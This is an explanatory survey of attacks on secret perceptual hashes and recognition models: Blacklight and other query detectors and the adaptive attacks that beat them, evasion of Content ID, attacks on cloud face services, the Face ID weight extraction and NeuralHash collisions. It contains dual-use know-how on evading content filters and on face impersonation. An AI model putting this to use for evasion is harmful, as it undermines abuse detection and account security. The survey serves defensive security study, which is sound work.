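Jain and colleagues estimated how many false alarms looser thresholds would cause on WhatsApp, assuming 4.5 billion images a day and a list of 100,000 hashes. With PDQ, the system would wrongly flag about 1 million images a day at the strictest of three thresholds, 130 million at the middle one and 1.6 billion at the loosest. The attack could still alter photos enough to avoid a match at the loosest threshold.

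Some altered photos would then match a different entry on the list by chance. With 500,000 entries and the loosest threshold, only 23.4% of photos altered to avoid PDQ escaped every match. But an operator could hardly use that setting, because it would also flag a large share of innocent photos.

A server that doesn't return hashes gives an attacker much less information, but this may not be enough to prevent evasion. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a critique of client-side scanning, reports that Hao and colleagues evaded server-side scanning with only limited queries. It adds that alterations which confuse one perceptual hash are likely to confuse many others, so an attacker could develop much of the attack using a public hash function.

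### Watching for similar queries

Query attacks involve submitting many nearly identical inputs, which a defender can look for. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed keeping a record of past queries to recognise an attack in progress. That method checks each account separately and bans those that submit too many similar inputs. Li and colleagues give an example in which an attacker gets around it by changing accounts. The system detected and rejected 6 of the attack's 328 queries and answered the rest.

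Blacklight, the defence that Li and colleagues designed, compares each query with those from all accounts. It works as follows:

1. The server shifts the picture's brightness values by a secret random pattern, then rounds them so that tiny changes disappear.
2. It treats the picture as one long row of numbers and computes a cryptographic hash for each run of 20 neighbouring numbers, or 50 for larger photos.
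3. It keeps the 50 highest hash values. For a small CIFAR-10 picture, it chooses these from 3,053.
4. If more than 25 of the 50 match those of any single earlier query, it refuses to answer.

An exact hash works here because most of the runs in two nearly identical pictures are the same after rounding. Li and colleagues decided against perceptual hashes, which are designed to match pictures that differ more. One they tested wrongly flagged 67% of frames from ordinary videos, compared with 1.74% for Blacklight.

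Blacklight detected all eight attacks on each of four image tasks. For seven of the attacks, it first flagged a query after an average of 2 to 8 queries, and for the eighth it took up to 42. No attack succeeded within 100,000 queries when the server rejected every query Blacklight flagged. The check took 4 to 8 milliseconds for a small image, even with a million past queries on record.

The false alarm rate was below 0.1% in the main tests and 0.37% on a million ImageNet photos. A cloud service can refuse one query by mistake with little harm, but a video site that refuses to check an upload must either hold it back or let it through unchecked. Such a site also receives many innocent copies of the same clip.

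The random pattern in the first step is a small secret that does well on Carlini and colleagues' two tests, because the server can replace it whenever it clears its records. Li and colleagues tested an attacker who tried to work out Blacklight's settings and used them to decide how to spread changes across the picture. The attack succeeded up to 25% of the time without the secret pattern and never with it.

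### Attackers who adapt to the detector

Feng and colleagues found a different way past Blacklight. When the server refuses a query, the attacker learns that the query was too similar to an earlier one. The attacker can use these refusals to estimate how far apart queries need to be, then space out the remaining queries and replace any that the server still rejects. The attacker doesn't need to know the secret pattern or which detector is running.

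Feng and colleagues adapted six existing attacks in this way and tested each on 100 pictures per task. Against Blacklight, the standard versions of all six attacks never succeeded. The adapted NES succeeded 99% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 100% of the time on both ImageNet and a classifier trained to tell 307 people's faces apart. On the face classifier, it used 7,719 queries on average. Three other detectors also failed against at least one adapted attack.

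In some cases, the detector raised the attacker's costs only slightly. On CIFAR-10, it increased the number of queries NES needed from 900 to about 1,540. Commercial services charged $1 to $1.50 per 1,000 queries, so the extra queries would cost less than a dollar.

Blacklight did better when the system returned only decisions and the attacker wanted a specific answer. On ImageNet, the adapted HopSkipJump and a related method each succeeded only 50% of the time, averaging 27,620 and 37,924 queries respectively. But on the face classifier, the related method succeeded 93% of the time, averaging 8,931 queries. The combination of withholding scores and watching for similar queries therefore gave useful protection on ImageNet but not much on the face classifier.

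Feng and colleagues made Blacklight stricter by raising its similarity threshold from 0.5 to 0.7. This increased false alarms from 0.2% to 0.9%, yet every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. When Blacklight ran together with another detector, attacks succeeded between 63% and 95% of the time. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derive formal limits on how well such detectors can combine high detection with few false alarms.

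Several later defences claim to withstand Feng and colleagues' method:

- *AdvQDet* (2024) uses a neural network to compare queries. It reports detecting all six adapted attacks after an average of no more than three queries and reducing their success rate to 0%. Its tests also include an attacker who knows every detail of the detector.
- *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) links each query to the most similar earlier one and looks for suspicious patterns in the resulting chains. It reports better results than earlier detectors against both ordinary and adapted attacks.
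- *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) argues that attackers would have to add a large amount of noise to their queries to avoid its detector. It tests adapted versions of two attacks, HopSkipJump and the original decision-based attack, and gives each up to 50,000 queries to succeed.

These results are encouraging but not conclusive, because each comes from the people who proposed the defence. Li and colleagues had also found Blacklight secure in tests against attackers who knew how it worked, but attacks have continued to improve. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes a decision-based attack whose randomised version evades Blacklight, which caught competing attacks at least 95% of the time. Designers would have more reason to trust the newer detectors after other researchers had tried to break them.

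### When a rejected query costs more

Most of these studies count every query equally, but Debenedetti and colleagues argue that this makes attacks on security systems look cheaper than they are. Someone who uploads a harmless photo to a social network draws no attention. If the filter flags the photo, the network may restrict or close the account. They therefore calculate the cost of an attack as

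cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

where Q_total is the number of queries, c₀ is the small cost of making any query, Q_flagged is the number that the system flags, and c_flagged is the extra cost of each one. Existing decision-based attacks do badly on this measure, with between 50% and 84% of their queries flagged in tests on ImageNet. Score-based attacks usually start from the forbidden picture itself, so nearly all their queries would be flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues also doubt that many security systems return scores at all.

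An attacker can reduce the number of flagged queries by changing how they search for the boundary. Suppose the boundary could lie at any of 1,024 positions between an acceptable picture and a forbidden one. Bisection finds it in 10 queries, about half of them flagged. If the attacker instead moves one position at a time from the acceptable side, only the last query is flagged, but the search may take 1,024 queries. As a compromise, the attacker can move 32 positions at a time until the system flags a query, then search the last interval one position at a time. This takes at most about 64 queries, two of them flagged.

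Debenedetti and colleagues used such searches to build "stealthy" versions of existing attacks. The table gives approximate medians for ImageNet. Those for the stealthy versions were calculated from the ratios in their paper.

| Attack | Queries not flagged | Queries flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RayS | 84 | 244 |
| Stealthy RayS | 290 | 103 |
| HopSkipJump | 800 | 953 |
| Stealthy HopSkipJump | 1.1 million | 610 |

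Stealthy RayS avoids 141 flagged queries and adds about 200 unflagged ones, so it is the better choice once a flagged query is about one and a half times as bad for the attacker as an unflagged one. Stealthy HopSkipJump avoids about 340 flagged queries but adds more than a million unflagged ones, so it is the better choice only if a flagged query is over 3,000 times as bad.

Debenedetti and colleagues estimate from Facebook's and Twitter's published rules that the real ratio is between 1,000 and 10,000. Facebook restricted an account for a day after seven violations, but let users put 1,000 photos in one album. The researchers also attacked a commercial detector of adult images. Stealthy RayS needed 311 queries, of which 79 were flagged, while the ordinary version needed 225, of which 172 were flagged. At seven violations per account, the attacker would need 12 accounts with the stealthy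 version instead of 25.

*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) refines this approach by adapting both the boundary search and the gradient estimate to unequal costs, and reports improvements of up to 40% in some settings. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critical review, is more sceptical of the attacks, pointing out that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender. A stealthy search may also be easier for a detector like Blacklight to notice, because it uses a long series of nearly identical pictures. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't test their attacks against such detectors.

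When avoiding flagged queries matters enough to an attacker, a transfer attack may be the best choice even if it often fails, because the hidden system can flag only the finished example. If each attempt had an independent 40% chance of success, the attacker would expect 1.5 failures before succeeding, far fewer than the 103 flagged queries of stealthy RayS. In practice, one failure may be a sign that the next attempt will fail too.

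The consequences of a flagged upload vary widely between content matchers. YouTube does little to discourage repeated queries, since Content ID claims rarely affect a channel, but even one match against a list of known abuse images is a serious risk because it may be reported to the authorities.

The stealthy searches don't help a thief unlock a stolen phone, because they start from an input the system accepts, and any accepted face would already have opened the phone. The thief's best option is to prepare a face elsewhere, on a substitute model or on a practice phone, where the search can start from the thief's own enrolled face.

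## Tests on live commercial services

Researchers have also submitted altered songs and faces to commercial services whose model weights they could not see. These tests include factors that most laboratory experiments leave out, such as the service's own processing of each file, the threshold set by its operator and unannounced updates. But the researchers see only the service's answers, so they often can't tell why an attack worked or failed.

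### Content ID and a copy of Shazam

In *Adversarial Attacks on Copyright Detection Systems*, Saadatpanah, Shafahi and Goldstein (2019) tested YouTube's Content ID and AudioTag, a free website that identifies songs. They didn't know how either system computed its fingerprints, so they built a substitute from a method that the developers of Shazam, a song recognition app, had published in 2003.

Shazam's method turns a recording into a *spectrogram*, a chart showing how strong each frequency is at each moment. It marks the peaks, the points stronger than everything around them, and turns pairs of nearby peaks into short codes called hashes. Two recordings match if they share enough hashes. Peaks work well for this because ordinary noise rarely moves them.

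Saadatpanah and colleagues rewrote this method as a small network in which one layer smooths the sound, another computes the spectrogram and a third finds the peaks. They could then calculate a gradient, as an attacker with a model's weights would. On its project page, University of Maryland's *Attacks on copyright systems* (2019), the team says it chose Shazam's method because it was one of the few published methods known to have been used in industry, and because its hand-designed features were harder to attack than an ordinary neural network.

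To alter a song, the researchers needed a *loss*, a number that measures how well the altered version still matches the original. Their first loss counted the peaks that the two versions shared. Reducing it worked extremely well on their own model but transferred badly to other systems. A peak stopped counting as shared if it moved by a single position in the spectrogram, and such a small move might make no difference to a system that divided time or frequency a little differently.

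They designed a second loss that fell only when no peak remained near the original one, by a fixed margin. This forced larger changes, which were more likely to affect any system that relied on strong frequencies. The smoothing layer also helped by removing abrupt changes that would have worked only on the substitute. In a "remix" version of the attack, they added frequencies from another song so the change sounded more like music than noise.

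The 2019 paper used 30-second fragments of two songs, Stevie Wonder's "Signed, Sealed, Delivered" and Kesha's "Tik Tok". AudioTag and Content ID both recognised the original fragments and missed the altered ones. For the version published at a machine-learning conference in 2020, Saadatpanah and colleagues used top Billboard songs from the previous ten years, though they didn't state how many. Changes of the same size let 90% of the songs evade AudioTag and 67% evade Content ID.

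The table shows the size of the changes, with the signal scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The last column appears to be an average over the clip.

| System and attack | Largest change | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Own model, 90% of hashes removed | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| Own model, 95% removed | 0.023 | 0.005 |
| Own model, 99% removed | 0.038 | 0.006 |
| AudioTag, altered on the substitute | 0.03 | 0.02 |
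| AudioTag, random noise | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Content ID, altered on the substitute | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.08 |
| Content ID, random noise | 0.32 | 0.19 |

Listeners would not easily notice the changes needed to evade the researchers' own model or AudioTag. Those needed to evade Content ID were plainly audible, but the songs were still easy to recognise.

### The price of not knowing the model

One way to value secrecy is to compare the change an attacker needs without the model with the change they would need if they had it:

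price = ε_hidden / ε_known

For Content ID, ε_hidden was about 0.10. If we use the substitute's figures for ε_known, the ratio ε_hidden/ε_known is 0.10/0.012 ≈ 8.3 when the attacker must remove 90% of the hashes, and 0.10/0.038 ≈ 2.6 when the attacker must remove 99%. These ratios compare the maximum change. The ratio for the average change is higher, roughly 12 to 20, because the changes that fooled Content ID stayed close to their limit through most of the clip, while those that fooled the substitute were mostly small.

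The white-box figures are for the substitute model, not Content ID, so this calculation can't establish that secrecy turned an inaudible attack into an audible one. The same calculation for AudioTag gives 0.03/0.038 ≈ 0.8, which would mean that hiding the model made the attack easier. That is impossible, because an attacker with AudioTag's model could still submit the same altered song. The true ratio is at least 1, but how much higher is unknown.

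Content ID may have had sturdier fingerprints than Shazam. In that case, even an attacker with its model would have needed a fairly large change, and much of the gap would be due to good design instead of secrecy. The comparison also mixes two losses, since the researchers used the brittle one on their own model and the sturdier one on the live services. A more skilled attacker without the model might also have needed less than 0.10. Saadatpanah and colleagues note that none of them were audio experts and that their substitute model was rudimentary.

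The comparison with random noise is sounder because both attacks were on the same service. Knowing Shazam's method let the researchers fool AudioTag with about a quarter as much noise as random noise required, and Content ID with about a third as much. So a method published 16 years earlier helped against systems whose own methods were secret. AudioTag was so easy to fool that the researchers suspected its design resembled their substitute.

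The largest change to the signal is also a poor measure of how different an altered song sounds. Duan, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *Perception-Aware Attack*, asked 35 students to rate how different 60 altered music clips sounded from the originals. The largest change had a correlation of only 0.09 with the ratings, where 1 would mean that the two always rose together. The average change correlated better, at 0.39. A music pirate cares what listeners hear, and a song with a largest change of 0.10 could sound too bad to sell or still be good enough.

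### Later tests of music and video matching

Duan and colleagues used this finding to attack Content ID again. Their attacker doesn't know the algorithm or its settings and sees only whether YouTube recognises an upload. They added the song's own notes, played by other instruments, instead of calculating noise to add. The added notes create new peaks in the spectrogram but keep the melody and rhythm. In one example, a model trained on the students' ratings scored the added instruments at 2.23 and random noise at 3.86, on a scale where 5 is very noisy, even though the instruments had changed the loudness more.

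They report that their altered songs evaded YouTube's detector more often than songs altered by Saadatpanah and colleagues' method, and sounded much better. This weakens the idea that keeping the model secret forces attackers to ruin the music. An attacker who knows only that most audio fingerprints depend on strong frequencies can choose a change that listeners don't mind.

Some evasion has needed no model. *Topological fingerprints for audio identification* (2023) describes tracks that YouTube and SoundCloud did not detect as of 2016. The tracks had been altered with Music Obfuscator, a signal-processing program by the artist Ben Grosser. The set of tracks was small, and YouTube's Content ID may have changed a great deal since then.

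*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) tested open systems and separated calculated attacks from simple edits. It used the weights of CLAP, a neural network for audio, to add sound to 60 tracks. CLAP missed all of them, even when the added sound had only about a hundredth of the music's amplitude. The altered tracks did not fool Chromaprint, a different kind of fingerprinting system, at any strength. Two other fingerprinting systems missed up to 27% of the tracks, but mainly at the loudest setting, where the added sound acted as ordinary noise.

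So a calculated attack may fail if the attacker picks the wrong kind of substitute, and keeping the method secret makes that mistake more likely. This protection matters less because simple edits can also work. In the same study, shifting the pitch by a quarter of a semitone was typically enough to break a match in Chromaprint and the other two systems. The study didn't test commercial matchers, which may handle pitch shifts better than these open ones.

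Researchers know less about live video matching. *Counteracting temporal attacks in Video Copy Detection* (2025) found that altering a video's timing, for example by duplicating or deleting frames, exposed serious weaknesses in the method that won a competition run by Meta. *MAIA* (2025) introduces a way to attack music systems by regenerating the most important passages of a song, but tests it on recognising genres and cover versions. Neither result shows how Content ID would perform today.

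### False matches on cloud face services

Several companies sell face recognition as a cloud service. A customer sends two pictures and usually gets back a score for how similar the faces are. Anyone can open an account, so researchers have black-box access with scores, which is more access than a phone gives.

*SAP-DIFF* (2025) tried to cause false matches on three Chinese services, Face++, Aliyun and iFLYTEK. The attack adds a patch to a picture of one person so that the service mistakes them for another. The researchers first made the patches using a single substitute model, FaceNet, and then using several models together.

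| Service | Success with one substitute | Success with several |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 3.5% | 75.5% |
| Aliyun | 0% | 5.5% |
| iFLYTEK | 6% | 19.5% |

Secrecy seemed to protect all three services against attacks built with one substitute model, but when several were used it protected Aliyun fairly well and Face++ hardly at all. Even Aliyun's 5.5% is 550 times the false match rate of 1 in 10,000 that NIST asks for, although that rate is for strangers who match by chance, and the services may have used looser thresholds. Face++ may share more of its training data or design with the public models, but the test can't show this. *SAP-DIFF* suggests only that a more varied set of substitutes might work on more services.

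Two other studies tested Face++ and Aliyun but reported average scores instead of success rates. Their methods are meant to protect privacy by making a portrait match a different person. *Adv-CPG* (2025) used 100 pictures from each of two collections and averaged about 77.5 out of 100 on Face++ and 63.0 on Aliyun. *Flux-Guard* (2026) also reports high averages on both services.

Averages like these don't show how many false matches a customer would see. An average of 63 could mean that every picture scored 63 and none passed a threshold of 80, or that half scored 96 and passed while the other half scored 30. The averages do support one claim in *SAP-DIFF*, that Face++ was easier to fool than Aliyun.

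Many companies build their own face login on top of a cloud service, and often say publicly which one they use. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026) considers an attacker who buys access to the same service as the target. The attacker looks for a few "master faces" that between them match as many people as possible. In the matching formula, the aim is to choose faces x₁ to xₖ to maximise

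the share of users with ‖f(xᵢ) − r‖ ≤ τ for at least one i

where k is the number of attempts the login allows. Five random faces, with a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, would match about one user in 2,000. Master faces should match more. The attacker uses scores from the purchased service to learn how its templates are spread out, then rebuilds faces to cover them. The study reports beating the rate for random faces within the same number of attempts, including on systems built on Amazon Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service.

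The attacker sends the queries that reveal the model to Amazon through their own paid account, so, as with a practice phone, these queries don't count towards the target's limit on attempts. The attack suits someone who would be content with any account out of thousands, and is less useful for opening one particular person's account.

Cloud services limit how fast a customer can send queries. Kaznacheev and colleagues list default limits of 20 a minute for a free account on Microsoft's Azure Face, 10 a second for a paid one, and about 3 a second on Face++. They argue that these limits make large query attacks costly. But their own forehead pattern needed only about 10,000 similarity scores, which would take over eight hours on a free Azure account and 17 minutes on a paid one. The queries would cost $10 to $15 at the prices Feng and colleagues reported, $1 to $1.50 per 1,000.

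### Evasion and vendor updates

The best-known attempts to evade cloud face services came from people trying to protect their privacy. Users of a tool called Fawkes alter their photos before posting them online. If a company later collects the photos and uses them to enrol the person, its stored record r should be wrong, and the system should fail to recognise a new, unaltered picture. *Fawkes* (2020) reported that this protected users completely against Azure Face.

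A year later, *LowKey* (2021) tested Fawkes on the same service and got nearly the opposite result. Azure still recognised 74.2% of new pictures of people who had used Fawkes. Amazon Rekognition ranked the right person first for 77.5% of these pictures and in the top 50 for 94.9%. *LowKey* described its own method as almost flawless on both services.

Microsoft may have improved its model between the two tests, or the researchers may have used different photos, settings or versions of Fawkes. Nobody outside Microsoft could check, because they couldn't run the old model, but the cause made little difference to anyone who had relied on the 2020 result.

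In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021), Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues studied the effect of updates with open models, which researchers can order by date. They used pictures of 530 celebrities and measured how often each model misidentified a person whose online photos had all been processed with a protection tool. They repeated each test with 20 different people.

The original Fawkes, which was downloaded 500,000 times, substantially affected only the model it had been designed on. A version from April 2021 caused a 100% error rate on a newer model and worked on several others, but failed on MagFace, which had come out a month earlier. MagFace and the model with the 100% error rate were trained on the same collection of photos, had the same general type of architecture, and differed mainly in their training loss. LowKey still worked on MagFace but failed on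 a face recognition model that the researchers had adapted from CLIP.

If a company trains a new model after a leak, old adversarial examples may stop working even when the training photos stay the same, though this depends on the attack. Examples designed for CLIP-based models can also fool them, so a new model may be safe only from old attacks.

Someone who posts an altered photo can't change the copies that others have already collected, so the photo has to fool every later model. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues showed that a company can defeat the alterations without waiting for a better model. They ran ordinary photos through the alteration tools Fawkes and LowKey and trained a model on the results. This cut the model's error rate on protected users from 55–77% to about the rate for everyone else. Secrecy helps the company because people who post photos usually can't query its model and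 never learn whether their protection worked.

The order is reversed for someone trying to get through a login or an upload filter, because the company has to deploy its model first and the attacker can then adjust each new attempt. Updating the model forces the attacker to start again but doesn't stop them. A pirated video falls between these two cases. Its uploader alters it after YouTube has chosen its matching function, but the video stays on YouTube's servers, where a later function could still find it.

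A more recent test shows how much the reported success of evasion depends on the threshold. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026) found that protection on Amazon Rekognition reached 74% at best. Researchers often set the threshold so that 1% of pairs of different people match by mistake. Rekognition never scored two different people above 10, so every threshold above 10 gave no false matches, and no single threshold met the 1% rule. The study therefore reports a range of results. A customer with a high threshold would miss many more altered faces than one with a low threshold.

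The study's tests on commercial services used between 99 and 300 pictures. With samples of that size, a measured rate of 74% has a margin of error of about 5 to 9 percentage points, so small differences between methods or vendors may be due to chance.

### Cloud services and phones with depth cameras

An attacker controls exactly what a cloud service's model receives, because the service reads the pixel values that the attacker calculated and uploaded. Saadatpanah and colleagues make the same point about music, which users can upload to a website without playing it into a microphone. They note that even white-box attacks are difficult when an alteration has to pass through a sensor, because it must survive changes in distance, angle and light.

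Face ID adds another obstacle, because it works from infrared images and depth maps, not colour photos. An attacker would need a physical object that looks right in infrared, has the right shape and passes as a live face. A 75.5% success rate on Face++ is therefore almost useless for estimating the chance of unlocking an iPhone.

The phone's protection could come mostly from the camera, the anti-spoofing network and the limit on attempts, with the secrecy of the weights adding little. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Apple's matching network is harder to fool than Amazon's or Alibaba's. Cloud services leave most of these protections to their customers. A bank that uses one for its login might add its own check for a live face, so a successful test on the service alone would not show that someone could get into an account.

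### What a live test can prove

A successful attack shows that the service was vulnerable to that kind of input on the day of the test. Content ID missed altered songs when Saadatpanah and colleagues tested it, so keeping its fingerprint function secret had not been enough to protect it. YouTube may have fixed the weakness since then.

A failed attack proves much less than a successful one. Someone who stopped after *SAP-DIFF*'s test with one substitute model might have called Face++ robust. In 2020, *Fawkes* called it extremely robust after testing it with a different attack.

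Small samples add to the problem, as they did in the SHIELD study. The percentages in *SAP-DIFF* are all multiples of 0.5, which would fit 200 attempts on each service. If so, the true rate on Aliyun could be as high as about 1.5%, even though the measured rate was 0%.

Live tests can't isolate the effect of secrecy. When YouTube fails to claim an altered song, the fingerprints may have stopped matching, or a few may still match but cover too little of the song to meet the rights holder's settings. To measure how much secrecy helps, someone would have to attack the same system with and without access to its weights, as the SHIELD researchers did. For a live service, only the operator or a tester it gives the weights to can do that.

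## Models recovered from phones and software

A company that runs its model on a server decides who gets a copy, but a model that runs on a phone goes to every buyer. To stop people from using it elsewhere, the company has to rely on encryption or on software that is hard to read. Outsiders have tried to recover several such models, including the one behind Face ID.

### The Face ID weight file

Wish Wu, a security researcher at the Chinese company Ant Group, described his attempt on Face ID at the Black Hat Asia conference in May 2021. More than a year earlier, a key had leaked that decrypts the *firmware*, or built-in software, of the iPhone XR's Secure Enclave. According to the abstract of his talk, *Apple Neural Engine Internal* (2021), Wu wondered why nobody had published the Face ID model since the leak.

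With the firmware decrypted, Wu could follow how the phone loads its files. His slides for *Apple Neural Engine Internal* explain that the enclave fetches an encrypted file from the phone's main storage, checks that nobody has altered it, decrypts it and passes it to the program that operates the Secure Neural Engine. He labelled the file "FaceID weights(?)", so he wasn't certain what it contained, but in the abstract he refers more confidently to the parameters of the Face ID neural network. He reports that the key to them was stored in the firmware with no protection of its own.

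Wu's account suggests that the iPhone XR protected the weights with a fixed key, presumably the same in every phone running that firmware. Anyone with the leaked firmware key could therefore read this fixed key and decrypt the weights. The leak didn't expose anyone's template, because templates have a different key on each phone. When the key to an earlier version of the enclave's firmware leaked in 2017, Help Net Security's *Decryption key for Apple iOS Secure Enclave Processor firmware revealed* (2017) likewise reported that people could inspect the firmware but user data was not at risk.

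Wu still couldn't run the model, because he didn't know how the numbers in the file fitted together. For example, 36,864 weights could belong to a layer that reads 3 by 3 patches from 64 input pictures and produces 64 output pictures (3 × 3 × 64 × 64), or to one that reads single points from 192 pictures and produces 192 (192 × 192). The enclave sets up the right calculation by writing values to numbered hardware locations called registers. Wu could record these values, but Apple publishes no manual for the registers, and he marked their meaning as still unknown.

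He apparently had the weights but not the design, the reverse of a gray-box attacker. This is bad for the defender, because the design is usually easier to work out than the weights. It has to fit the number of weights in the file, and developers often borrow published designs. An attacker can also test a guess, since the right design should place two captures of the same face close together.

Part of the obstacle has since shrunk, because Bryngelson (2026), in *Apple Neural Engine*, worked out much of how the ordinary Neural Engine, which apps use, operates by measuring it and reverse-engineering Apple's software for it. The work covers phone chips from the A11 to the A18, including the iPhone XR's A12. But Bryngelson measured only two Mac chips, the M1 and M5, and Apple's current tools for the engine don't support chips as old as the A12. In those older chips, the Secure Neural Engine was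 also a separate part of the enclave, so its registers may differ from the ordinary engine's.

In phones with an A14 chip or later, the enclave uses the ordinary engine in a secure mode, so Bryngelson's findings may apply more directly. An attacker would still have to get past the firmware encryption on one of those phones to use them.

Nobody appears to have published a rebuilt Face ID model. Someone may have one privately, but public sources alone show that the weights had less protection than the templates. According to Wu's conference biography, he also bypassed Face ID on an iPhone X through his AI research. The biography gives no details, so it isn't evidence that he had the weights or needed them.

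### NeuralHash

Apple lost control of another model about two weeks after announcing what it was for. In August 2021, it proposed to look for known images of child sexual abuse among the photos that users upload to iCloud Photos, its online photo storage. Apple (2021) described the steps in a security review:

1. A neural network called NeuralHash turns each photo into a short hash on the phone.
2. The phone compares the hash with an encrypted list of hashes of known illegal images, but the encryption prevents it from learning the result. It attaches the result, still encrypted, to the upload.
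3. Apple's servers can open the results only when an account has enough matches, initially 30. They then see a low-resolution copy of each matching photo and nothing about the others.
4. A second, independent hash function on the servers checks these copies against the known images.
5. Apple staff look at the copies that remain, and report the account only if they see abuse.

The threshold of 30 was meant to make chance errors harmless. Apple had compared 100 million innocent photos with the list and found three false matches. It cautiously assumed a much higher rate of 1 in a million. At that rate, an account with a million photos would have one false match on average. If false matches occur independently, the chance of 30 or more is about

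e⁻¹ / 30! ≈ 10⁻³³

which is far below the 1 in a trillion that Apple promised. But the calculation says nothing about false matches that someone makes on purpose, because a person who can make one can make 30.

Apple didn't describe NeuralHash as a secret, and pointed out in its review that security researchers could inspect the code, since every device would carry the same copy. But Apple hadn't published the network, so anyone who wanted to test it had to extract it.

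On 17 or 18 August (reports differ on the day), a GitHub user called Asuhariet Ygvar posted a version of Apple's NeuralHash model that ran on an ordinary computer. In a statement that iHorseHead copied to a MacRumors forum (*AppleNeuralHash2ONNX*), Ygvar said the model had been on iPhones since iOS 14.3, hidden under misleading names. According to *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021), someone claimed within hours to have found a *collision*, two different images with the same hash. OSnews credits a collision to a user called Cory Cornelius.

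The misleading names apparently kept the model hidden while nobody had a reason to look for it. Once Apple announced the plan, the names delayed outsiders by only days. Apple replied that the rebuilt version was not the final one, but the final version would also have had to run on users' phones.

Schneier on Security's *Apple’s NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (2021) criticised Apple for considering the cryptography but not how attackers would treat the system as a whole. That is a little unfair, because Apple's review did discuss images altered to cause false matches, and Apple included the second hash to reject them.

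### Attacks with the recovered weights

Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, recovered the network from a Mac and tested it more thoroughly. It has 1.8 million weights and turns a picture into 128 numbers. The system multiplies these by a fixed table to get 96 totals, then records only whether each total is positive or negative, which gives a 96-bit hash. The researchers checked their copy against a separately extracted version by hashing 100,000 photos, and the results differed by one bit in one hash.

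They used only ordinary photos, with pictures of dogs standing in for the list of illegal images. Because they had the weights, they could calculate a gradient and use it to alter the photos. They tried this on 10,000 photos and gave 90.8% of them exactly the same hash as an entry on the list. Most of the changes were hard to see, though some left patches of colour. For each photo, they chose the entry whose hash was already closest, so matching one particular entry would probably be harder.

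Evasion was even easier. The researchers changed the hash of every photo they tried, and could change more than half of the hash's bits with only a small loss of image quality. Changing a single bit might not have been enough, because Apple's design also allowed for hashes that were close but not identical.

Struppek and colleagues think that restricting access to the model would make gradient-based attacks hardly feasible. For false matches, this agrees with the SHIELD experiment, in which attackers without the weights never forced the answer they wanted. For evasion, it is too optimistic, because Jain and colleagues had already evaded other perceptual hashes without knowing how they worked, as long as they could compute hashes. Struppek and colleagues also found that ordinary edits in photo software, made without any access to the model, changed many of the hash's bits, and they accept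 that secrecy wouldn't help against these edits.

### Apple's second hash

After the collisions appeared, Apple pointed to the independent check on its servers, according to Roboflow's *NeuralHash Collisions*. Apple had already described the check in a security review, which MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) dates to 13 August, several days before Ygvar's post. The security blog Educated Guesswork notes that the original announcement had left out the check.

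The second hash was a defence that relied on secrecy. Apple never published the function or sent it to phones, and the hash was useful only if attackers could not design an image to fool it.

The second check, on the servers, would have done well on one of Carlini and colleagues' tests, that a secret should be impossible to extract. An uploader would get almost no feedback. The result of the NeuralHash comparison would be hidden even from the phone, the servers would run the second check only after 30 matches, and the first visible sign of success might be a disabled account. A query attack that needs hundreds of answers would not work.

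Replacing the function would have been harder. As with PhotoDNA, the child safety organisations would have had to compute new hashes from the original images, and for that they would have needed either the secret function or a protected way of running it.

An attacker could also hope that an image made to fool NeuralHash, and perhaps some public functions too, would happen to fool the hidden one. Suppose each image has an independent 1% chance of doing so. Among 30 images, the chance that at least one passes is

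1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

while the chance that all 30 pass is 10⁻⁶⁰. Apple's review doesn't specify how many images must pass before staff look at an account, so outsiders couldn't tell which figure was closer to the truth.

An image that passed both checks would still have to look like abuse to one of Apple's reviewers. If the secret had failed, the likely result was wasted time for the reviewers, and an innocent user would probably have kept their account, so this was a sensible place to use secrecy. Hiding the function also took little away from users, because it could only reject matches, not create them, although a hidden function does seem to conflict with Apple's aim of a system in which users didn't have to trust any single organisation.

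The second hash gave no protection against evasion. It examined only photos that NeuralHash had already matched, so a photo altered to evade NeuralHash would never reach it. Apple's only defence against evasion was NeuralHash itself, which anyone with a Mac could reverse-engineer.

Apple later withdrew the plan after strong criticism over privacy and security, according to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*. Much of the criticism concerned surveillance and would have applied even if the model had stayed hidden. NeuralHash is still on Apple's devices, for a purpose the company hasn't disclosed. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel extracted it again from an iPhone running iOS 16.2. They also recovered and tested a changed version that seems to have been on Macs since early 2024, and it made false matches at nearly the same rate.

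### False matches without any alteration

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, of KU Leuven, looked for different, unaltered photos that have the same NeuralHash. Their method requires only the ability to compute hashes, not knowledge of the design. An ideal 96-bit hash would produce its first collision after about 2⁴⁸ (280 trillion) images. They found 12 collisions between clearly different pictures among 202,599 photos of celebrities' faces, the first after about 70,000 hashes, but none among photos without people.

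Because faces resemble one another, their hashes were spread over far fewer values than 96 bits allow. In an ideal hash, each bit is 1 for half of all images, but for the face photos, 30 of the 96 bits were 1 less than 35% or more than 65% of the time. Many bits also tended to agree with one another.

The paper claims to be the first to show such natural collisions in NeuralHash. That is doubtful, because wiert.me's *some links related to apples neuralhash algorithm as it was reverse engineered* (2021) already listed a catalogue of them by the computer vision company Roboflow. The systematic measurement on faces does seem new. Apple told the researchers that it had reproduced all their results.

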